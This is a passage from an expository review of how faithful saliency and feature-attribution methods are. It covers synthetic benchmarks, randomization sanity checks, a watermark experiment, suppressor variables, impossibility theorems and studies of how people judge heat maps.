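Kim and colleagues tested ten saliency methods, some in several versions, on all seven rules. One of their measures was intersection-over-union, the overlap score from the previous section. They compared the pixels in the relevant objects with the same number of the map's brightest pixels, and counted an overlap of 0.5 or more as a pass. Most methods passed on average when only one object mattered, but none did when objects interacted.

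Overlap depends only on the brightest pixels, so it can miss weaker attribution to the wrong object. The researchers therefore mainly measured the share of all attribution that fell on the relevant objects, again with a pass mark of 0.5. On this measure, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and a related method, DeepLIFT, narrowly passed on average even when objects interacted. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded in every bucket the researchers checked for the two-box rule, but no method did so for any of the four conditional rules.

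The averages also hid large differences between pictures. Even when only one object mattered, adding an irrelevant object shifted some attribution away from the relevant one. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object in the researchers' sample pictures, whichever rule the network followed. In one picture, the large box looked most important even for a network that used only the letter. Someone who didn't know the rule couldn't have worked it out from these maps, and might have assumed the rule that seemed natural to them.

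Part of the poor overlap may reflect imprecision. Under some rules, the small box is the only relevant object in certain pictures. If a map marks a 4 × 4 square one pixel too far right and one too low, the square shares 9 pixels with the box and the two together cover 23. The overlap is 9/23, or 0.39, which is too low to pass. But imprecision can't explain the cases in which a map gave more attribution to irrelevant objects than to relevant ones. These cases were common for the rules that involved several objects.

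### Networks that may not follow the rule

The most direct way to know a network's rule for certain is to set its weights by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this in *XAI-Units* for several small networks that work on tables of numbers. The simplest computes a weighted sum, so the right attribution follows from the weights. In another network, one feature cancels another, much as a normal temperature is less reassuring when a patient has recently taken a fever-reducing drug.

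All the methods did well on the weighted sum. The cancelling features were harder, and results depended on how the network implemented the rule. Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 on the handmade network and 0.060 on a network trained to do the same task. Lee and colleagues think this is because the cancellation in the handmade network makes the relevant gradients zero, while a trained network spreads the calculation over many units. An attribution method can therefore fail on a handmade network for reasons that matter much less in a trained one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on handmade networks may not represent real-world performance.

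Handmade networks are still useful for finding mistakes in software. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a task where it should have had none. The researchers traced the error to a normalisation step that a popular software library applied in the wrong place. Correcting the placement reduced it to zero.

For images, XAI-Units uses trained networks, so the evidence they rely on is again uncertain. It places shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. For a convolutional network, three attribution methods placed 94–96% of the attribution on the foreground object when the backgrounds didn't predict the class, and 50–53% when they did, so the maps changed in the right direction. For a vision transformer, only 68–71% was on the object even when the backgrounds didn't predict the class. Either the methods were less accurate for that network or the network responded more to the background.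 Its test accuracy was 82%, too low to rule out the second possibility.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object more generally to giving each image the same correct explanation regardless of which network is being explained. This objection applies less to BAM and SMERF because the researchers tested what their networks used.

Even when the correct answer for a model is known, a test may be of limited use if its scoring is too coarse. Rawal and colleagues consider a model that multiplies two features by 0.7 and 0.3. Some common scores depend only on the order and signs of the importance values, so an explanation would get the same mark if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, although the second feature would then hardly matter. A follow-up on groups of models that perform equally well, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate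 Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), reports that someone can make attribution methods produce false explanations by switching to another model with identical predictions, and that existing tests rate these explanations highly.

Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE that needs no correct explanation for comparison. It measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. AXE uses only real examples from the dataset, which avoids unnatural inputs, but a feature can predict an output without causing it. If every boat in a set of images is on water, such a test would have little basis for preferring an explanation that highlights the water to one that highlights the boat. AXE is designed for tabular data, where correlated features raise the same difficulty.

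*A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) introduced artificial images in which every pixel has a defined importance, and checked these values against maps from LIME, an attribution method. The close match persuaded the researchers that their values were correct. They had first found LIME highly faithful in a controlled experiment, but a benchmark checked against LIME is still a poor test of LIME, and it would also favour methods that make the same mistakes.

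### From artificial pictures to photographs

Images of white boxes on a black background have little in common with ordinary photographs. Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct maps for real images, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Kim and colleagues similarly treat SMERF scores as a rough upper limit on performance in realistic settings. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the methods' worst results fell further, and all the methods were now far below the pass mark in their worst bucket even when only one object mattered.

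The black background may have made some methods look better than they were. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between that pixel and the baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel ends up with a score of zero whatever the network has learned, so all the attribution must fall on the white objects. In a photograph, background pixels are usually not black, so they can get nonzero scores. This is a reason to read SMERF's good averages cautiously, and a ranking of methods on black pictures may not hold for photographs.

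Poor results on artificial pictures are stronger evidence. They show that users can't assume a method is faithful just because it is popular or its maps look sensible, though they don't show that any particular map of a real photograph is wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before interpreting the real network, developers plant a known feature in their own data, train a network that has to use it, and check that their chosen method finds it. This test is closer to the eventual use than a general benchmark is, although a planted watermark may be easier to find than a natural spurious correlation.

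### Measuring importance part by part

More recent benchmarks often measure what a network uses instead of trying to make it follow a rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of artificial birds with interchangeable parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The combination of parts determines the bird's class. As in the boat example, researchers measure how much a wing matters by erasing it and recording how far the network's score falls. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the altered picture resembles ones the network was trained on.

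This works even if the network is inaccurate. If it relies on the tail when it should use the beak, the measurement will show that the tail matters. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to black-and-white silhouettes, time series tracing the birds' outlines, and tables of numbers. They compared nine attribution methods, though not every method on every kind of data. The table shows how closely the methods' importance scores matched the measured ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

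| Data | Highest average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.38 (DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients) | 0.29 (LIME) |
| Time series | 0.52 (RISE) | 0.01 (KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP) |
| Tables of numbers | 0.98 (gradient) | 0.56 (LIME) |

No method was consistently faithful, and the ranking also depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest match on silhouettes but was the best at telling important areas from randomly chosen ones. The gradient method did no better than chance at this. LIME first divides the picture into regions, which helped it tell the bird from the background but did not help it identify the important parts of the bird.

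The gradient method's near-perfect result on tables is probably due largely to the definition of importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lowered each feature by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in the output, which is almost what a gradient measures. If they had instead replaced each feature with zero, another method might have come first. Removing one part at a time also makes both the beak and the tail appear unimportant if either one is enough for the network.

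Artificial data can also help researchers choose between the scores they use on real photographs. Domeniconi and colleagues tested how well several such scores matched the true quality of maps on their geometric shapes and on FunnyBirds. Average Drop, the score that a map marking every pixel can maximise, matched it least well on both datasets. ROAD did better, and their own score, which combines ROAD with measures of a map's compactness and stability, did best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on the birds. They note that their pictures lack the variety of natural scenes, so the ranking may not hold for photographs.

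## Maps that look right whatever the network learned

A saliency map can match human intuition because of the picture, whatever the network has learned. Objects in photographs usually have sharp outlines, so a procedure that marks outlines will mark the object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed this with an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like the maps from some popular attribution methods. They warned that people who interpret such edges as an explanation may be showing confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

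### Scrambling the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the network. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the first, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

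The gradient method and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Both failing methods' maps hardly changed in the weight test, even when every layer had random weights. In the label test, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit for a network that had learned nothing useful about digits.

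For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers. Ranking the pixels by the absolute size of their scores gave a similar order before and after randomisation. But when the ranking also considered whether each score was positive or negative, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same early drop. The signs therefore depended on the learned weights, but a heat map of absolute values does not show them.

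The bird stays visible partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Even if the gradients are random, the product keeps much of the picture's structure.

Edges can appear for a different reason. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale picture, discards the negative responses and adds up the rest. If w₋₁,₋₁ to w₁,₁ are the filter's nine weights, the gradient of the output with respect to the pixel in row i and column j is

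gradient = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖ,ₘ, with k and m running from −1 to 1

Here a is 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, the response is the same everywhere, so all nine values of a are equal and every pixel has the same gradient. At an outline, some values are 1 and others are 0, so the gradient changes. Both random and learned weights produce this pattern.

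Heap, Lawson and colleagues later applied the same check to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a language model's internal activity into separate features, on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another model then wrote a short description of each feature. The descriptions often predicted the features' activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially when the models were larger. Features from the random copies tended to respond to only one or a few words or word fragments, but the usual scores don't measure this difference.

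### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of pictures may explain the failures. If a picture contains only a digit, a correct map would mark the digit for a trained network and could reasonably mark it for a random one too. They therefore combined pairs of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of categories. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but marked both pictures for a random one, so it passed.

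They conclude that the test may be so easy that it can't distinguish between methods. But their evidence consists of example maps, and on the BAM benchmark guided backpropagation had barely distinguished between networks trained for different tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test also favors noisy maps, because two unrelated noisy maps are barely similar. A method that drew random dots would pass easily, and gradients in deep networks often resemble noise.

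Randomising only the top layers also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers preserve even more of the original computation. When the researchers randomised a late layer, the network's scores for the 1,000 categories still correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also look similar.

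Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rank methods by this test alone, but they accept that a map should depend on the network's weights. Their point about lower layers can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when every layer was random, although the network's architecture might. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the test, randomising all the layers, but leaves out the structural similarity score that Binder and colleagues criticised.

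### The watermark experiment

A random network is an artificial comparison, since nobody would use one. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a well-known case in which a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. It instead compares working networks that had learned different things about the same watermark.

They started with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the collection by adding a translucent logo with some text near the top of the pictures:

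- **Informative:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- **Uninformative:** 50% of each had it.
- **Absent:** none had it.

For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random divisions of the pictures and five random starts. They tested every network on new pictures from all three versions. The table gives the average AUROC, the chance that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would give 0.50.

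| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with an informative watermark used it, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative. Networks trained with an uninformative watermark did equally well in all three tests.

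Next, the researchers made maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Gradient SHAP, which approximates Shapley values using gradients, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. They ignored the signs of the scores and calculated

relative importance = average score of the watermark's pixels / average score of all pixels

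The watermark covered 12% of the picture, so a relative importance of 2 means it received about 24% of the total attribution. The table shows averages for pictures of dogs. The first three columns of numbers are for pictures with a visible watermark, and the last gives the range across the three kinds of training for the same pictures without one.

| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training | No watermark in picture |
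|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.01–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.04–1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.04–1.19 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.06–1.21 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 0.97–1.15 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.05 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark for every kind of network, and most strongly for the networks that had never seen it in training. Whether the watermark was visible explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance (measured by R²), depending on the method. Whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

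These figures understate the role of training. R² is based on squared differences, which exaggerates the gap between large and small effects. For Integrated Gradients and the networks trained with an informative watermark, making the watermark visible raised its relative importance by 0.69. Training with an informative rather than an uninformative watermark raised it by 0.16, about a quarter as much. The low R² also excludes the networks trained without the watermark. When they are included, the kind of training explains 8% to 31% of the variation, though mainly because those networks' maps gave the watermark the most attribution.

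Because the watermark was always in the same place, networks trained with an informative watermark could also have treated an empty area there as evidence for a cat. Yet in pictures without a watermark, Integrated Gradients gave that area a relative importance of only 1.11 for these networks, compared with 1.04 for networks trained with an uninformative watermark.

### Edges or brightness?

The edge filter in the table subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours, so it gives zero in an evenly coloured area. Its maps looked much like those from the attribution methods, which suggests that those methods mostly marked edges. Clark and colleagues tested this by reversing the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same to a person, newly trained networks did about equally well, and the edge filter's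 output changed only in sign.

Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave more attribution to the watermarked area when the watermark was visible. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave that area less. Integrated Gradients did too, except for networks trained without the watermark, where there was no clear change. These three methods were therefore responding mainly to the size of the pixel values, and only the other two are comparable to an edge filter.

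This probably happens because all three methods multiply gradients by pixel values, or do something close to it. With a baseline of zero, a bright watermark gets a high score under the usual encoding because zero means black and the watermark is far from black. Reversing the encoding makes zero mean white, which is close to the watermark's colour. Part of the effect therefore follows from what these methods measure, but a reader looking at the heat map is unlikely to know that it depends on how the software stores white.

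A second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, varied the lightness of whole images. When darkness was associated with animals and brightness with vehicles, the networks used lightness as a clue, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness became uninformative. Every method except deconvolution assigned more attribution to lightness in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned. Deconvolution, as it should, assigned extra attribution to lightness in both dark and bright pictures, and only for networks trained with lightness as a clue.

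### How far the watermark result extends

For these methods and networks, a highlighted watermark is very weak evidence that the network learned to rely on it. As an invented example, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that it did. If a map would highlight the watermark 95% of the time when the network relies on it and 90% of the time when it doesn't, seeing the highlight raises the probability only to 31%. This is why a comparison network is useful. Without one, a reader who already suspects the watermark will probably treat the map as confirmation.

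Clark and colleagues asked whether attribution follows the information a feature carries about the label, so their study doesn't show that the maps were wrong about what influenced each network's output. A watermark can affect a network that never learned anything about it, because it is unfamiliar. The networks trained without a watermark did slightly worse when one appeared, so the maps that highlighted it may have been partly correct. AUROC measures performance over a whole set of pictures, so a better check on faithfulness would have been to record how much each network's score changed when the watermark was added to a single picture.

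The networks were also small, with three convolutional layers, and the researchers trained them from scratch on 6,720 pictures. Large pretrained networks may behave differently. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 networks with up to 303 million parameters and found that pretraining usually made maps depend more on the learned weights. However, neither pretraining nor greater size consistently improved the maps' overlap with regions people had marked.

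The choice of methods also limits the result. Three of the five methods are closely related, all five ran with default settings, and Grad-CAM was not included. Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests and responded to the network's task on BAM, so it might have distinguished the three kinds of network better.

Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference between the networks. A network that associates the watermark with dogs should give it scores that favour "dog", while a network for which it is uninformative might give it a mixture of positive and negative scores. Signed maps could have shown this, since the signs in Integrated Gradients change quickly when the weights change. Using absolute values is still a fair way to test the heat maps many people see, which show only how important each area is.

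No published reply or replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The most useful replication would use a large pretrained network, Grad-CAM and signed scores.

### Features that cancel noise

A network may also rely on a feature that carries no information about the label. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two features. The label z is either 1 or −1, and η is random noise:

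x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

The feature x₁ contains the label mixed with noise, while x₂ contains only the noise. The four cases below use noise of 2 or −2.

| Label z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

x₂ alone doesn't help predict the label, because it is equally likely to be 2 or −2 for either label. The sign of x₁ matches the label in only two of the four cases. But subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the noise and always gives the right label. The best linear model therefore has weights 1 and −1, and the gradient method gives both features the same importance, apart from the sign.

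A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative feature. Suppose each feature has its own noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c between them. Wilming and colleagues show that the best weights then have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

If c = 0.8 and the noise in x₁ is twice as large as the noise in x₂, the ratio is −1.6. A map of the weights would make x₂ look like the main evidence.

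Most of the methods that Wilming and colleagues analysed gave some importance to the suppressor, x₂. So did pixel flipping, a removal test like the deletion test, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse. The "pattern" method, which uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, was an exception. In the simple example the output equals z, which is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ gets zero importance.

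Whether giving importance to x₂ is a mistake depends on the choice of ground truth. The model relies on x₂, so the attribution is true to the model. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label, a definition that is closer to being true to the data.

Readers may mistake the model's use of a feature for a fact about the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives the example of a brain region that a map marks as important for predicting a disease. People will typically assume that the region is associated with the disease or even helps cause it, but the model may be using it only to remove noise from another region. An expert might also reject a good model because the region makes no medical sense. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that such noise-removing features,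 called suppressors, may often fail to match what experts expect.

This may also have happened in the watermark experiment. The translucent watermark altered the pixels beneath it, so a network trained on images with an uninformative watermark could have learned to subtract its effect. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" such a network to ignore the watermark could make it worse.

### What attributions cannot reveal

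Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can't reliably answer a question many users ask, which is how the output would change if a feature changed a little. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores for all the features add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
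- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model could be any of a wide class of functions, including ones made of joined straight lines. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

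With one feature, completeness alone is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the feature's current value is 1. Completeness then requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The three invented models below follow straight lines between the values shown and continue in the same direction beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
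|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A and B have the same score but behave differently near 1. Model C has a score of zero even though its output responds to the feature. The score depends on how the model behaves between the baseline and the current value, while the user is asking how it behaves close to the current value.

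The general result concerns someone who uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output responds to this feature" and "it doesn't". Sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting a response, and specificity is the chance of correctly detecting that there is none, each for the least favourable model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

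Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The proof constructs two models, one for each behaviour, that have the same attribution, much like A and B.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the attribution for any particular trained network is misleading. The researchers therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The image result has limited relevance to saliency maps, because the researchers tested single pixels and users usually care about whole regions.

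The theorem still allows attributions to work for linear models, and the gradient to correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. So in the earlier example of a function that rises and then stays flat, the zero gradient at x = 2 is correct for small changes, even though it seemed to count against the gradient method.

Users can also change the feature many times and run the model on each version. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the network's output can't change too abruptly. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Someone who already suspects the watermark can test it with far fewer runs by erasing all of it, although that tests only one change.

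Others have looked for conditions under which attributions help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other inputs. By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because functions with the same value and slope at one point can differ everywhere else. It becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slope and curvature are small. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones.

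Günther and colleagues prove this only for tabular data, but it clarifies that a reader of any attribution has to combine the scores with some independently established limit on how the model can behave. People who assume that a network reasons as they do are also assuming a limit, but they haven't tested whether it is true.

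## What makes an explanation convincing to people

An explanation may convince people because it cites the evidence they would have used themselves, because they trust the system whatever it shows them, or because they like a neat picture. Most studies of people's beliefs and preferences measure how convincing an explanation is without separating these causes.

### HIVE: belief in wrong predictions

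*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of explaining an image classifier's predictions in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. Two of them, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. Grad-CAM works with an ordinary network, while BagNet is a network that scores small regions of the picture separately and adds up the scores to reach its answer. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are networks that compare parts of the picture with small patches from training pictures. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, and ProtoTree uses them to choose branches in a decision tree.

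The participants judged photographs from a collection of 200 bird species, which most people can't tell apart. The researchers also tested the two heat-map methods on ImageNet photographs. They hid the names of the predicted categories, so participants had to rely on the explanation instead of checking the answer against their own knowledge.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct.

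| | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants believed 60% of the wrong predictions and 71% of the correct ones. The explanations therefore helped them spot errors, but only a little.

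In the distinction task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, but accuracy varied widely. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they chose correctly for 71.2% of the bird pictures that the network had classified correctly, but for only 26.4% of those it had misclassified. When asked which answer the network had given for the misclassified pictures, they were right 53.6% of the time, so the maps helped them guess the network's answer but not judge whether it was right.

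The researchers also asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the model with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for medium-risk uses such as a grocery checkout, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. The question was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if errors had consequences for them. Still, participants said they would give up accuracy for explanations that had barely helped them find errors.

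### Confirmation bias or general trust?

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the results of the agreement task to confirmation bias. This bias affects how people search for information, interpret ambiguous evidence and remember it, according to a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson that *What's the Difference?* (2026) summarises. Confirmation bias requires an existing belief, but the participants in HIVE didn't know the predicted category and mostly couldn't have named the bird, so they had no answer of their own to confirm. At most, they started out expecting the model to be right.

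The study can't show how much the explanations added to that expectation. Every group saw explanations, because without them or a category name, participants would have had nothing to judge. Someone who ignored the explanations and assumed that the model was right about two times in three would have produced similar figures.

HIVE also provides some evidence that people do not prefer maps centred on the object. For Grad-CAM, participants' confidence in a prediction was almost uncorrelated with how well the map located the object. However, a map centred on a bird gives little reason to prefer one species over another, so participants may have sensibly ignored its position.

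In a second version of the ImageNet studies, participants saw the correct category name for each picture. Their accuracy in the distinction task fell in three of four comparisons. The researchers suggest that the name may have led people to favour maps that locate the named object, as the projection account would predict. But the largest fall was 3.6 points, and participants' scores varied so widely that chance could easily explain it.

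*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested confirmation bias more directly, by recording participants' decisions before and after they saw explanations. If conflicting explanations reinforced people's existing views, participants who saw them would revise fewer decisions and become more confident. The study found no strong evidence of this, because participants mostly kept their first answer whatever explanation they saw.

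Some people may hardly read an explanation once they agree with the answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants often didn't consider the explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched their own decision. The evidence in the explanation can't have been what convinced these people.

### How people rate heat maps

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps for photographs of cats and dogs. Participants knew the label and scored each map from 1 to 10 on how well the AI explained the animal in the picture.

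The researchers compared these ratings with two baselines. The first was the animal's outline. The second combined the areas that ten people marked as best explaining the label, giving more weight to areas chosen by more people and excluding any marks outside the outline.

Both baselines are human annotations, so they are circular in the same way as the pointing game. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure faithfulness.

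The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the human marks and 0.27 with the outline, so these baselines individually account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in ratings. People gave somewhat higher ratings to maps that marked what other people would mark, such as an animal's face. This fits a preference for human-like evidence, but the maps also differed in size and shape, and the study didn't vary the evidence independently.

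Most of the variation must come from something else. Participants never gave a map fewer than three points, even when it scored poorly on both baselines. Many of these low-scoring maps marked only one of several animals in the picture. Participants also seemed to mind more when a map missed part of the animal than when it highlighted background. That comparison is rough, because the two kinds of error occurred in different photographs, and the animals were often smaller in the photographs where the map highlighted too much background.

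The look of the map probably affects people's ratings as well. The researchers repeated the study with LIME, which produces blocky maps, on the same photographs and network. Participants rated the LIME maps lower than the smooth Grad-CAM maps, and the difference in quality against the baseline didn't explain this. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, though, because LIME and Grad-CAM can also mark different places.

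A neat map of the image regions a network relied on can be less accurate than an untidy one. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared compact maps confined to a signer's fingers with broader maps that covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Hiding everything outside the compact region made the network's confidence fall sharply, which suggests it had also been using the rest of the hand.

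### How the design of a map changes the judgement

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), 90 people judged whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object outlined in a photograph. One group saw heat maps, another saw contour lines, and a third saw solid masks that either showed or hid each pixel. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different display settings and selected all the ones they thought captured the object.

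The researchers chose maps that matched the object imperfectly. When a map spilled over the object's edges, participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions. When a map missed much of the object, they accepted an average of 2.41. They preferred the larger maps even though the researchers had asked them to check that the highlighted area was mostly limited to the object.

The design mattered most when the overlap was fairly good. A 0.1 increase in intersection-over-union added about 0.8 accepted versions for heat maps and contour lines, but only 0.4 for masks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people dismiss the fainter parts of a heat map as unimportant, which they can't do with a mask. Participants were also more likely to accept maps that looked almost two-coloured than maps with many levels of brightness.

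Participants in this study judged only how much a map overlapped an object and didn't have to consider what the network had used, so the study concerns perception rather than beliefs. The results still suggest how a reader could miss a network's partial reliance on the background. In the boat example, a map that covered both the boat and much of the water would probably look acceptable, because it would include the boat and the reader could dismiss the dimmer water as imprecision. A map of only the water would be much more likely to raise doubts.

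### Misreading highlighted words

People can also misread an explanation that gives the exact importance of each part of the input. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences from online reviews. Each word was shaded a deeper red the more important it was to a model that classified the review as positive or negative. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

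The researchers chose the colours at random, so a word's meaning and length had no systematic connection with its stated importance. Any effect of meaning or length on the ratings must have come from the reader.

The depth of the red had by far the largest effect on participants' ratings, so they did use the explanation. But they also gave higher ratings to words with a strong positive or negative meaning. Schuff and colleagues conclude that participants partly answered the easier question of what would matter to themselves instead of what mattered to the model. One participant gave a full stop only 3 points because they saw no reason for it to be important, even though they noted that the AI had coloured it red.

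Other effects had more to do with vision and practice. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words had a larger coloured area. Words in long sentences received lower ratings, and ratings gradually rose during the session.

The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. They then ran another English study, showing 60 people real importance scores from Integrated Gradients. The table shows which main effects were statistically significant with ordinary colour highlighting.

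| Influence on the rating | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Progress through the session | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour compared with the rest of the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |

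The effect of word length is therefore much better established than the effect of meaning, which appeared in only one study. The third study was a weaker test of meaning, though, because Integrated Gradients probably gives emotional words higher scores to begin with, which makes it harder to separate the reader's opinion from the colour. In their written comments, participants in the German study also often mixed their own opinion with the stated importance.

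### Belief bias can change which method looks best

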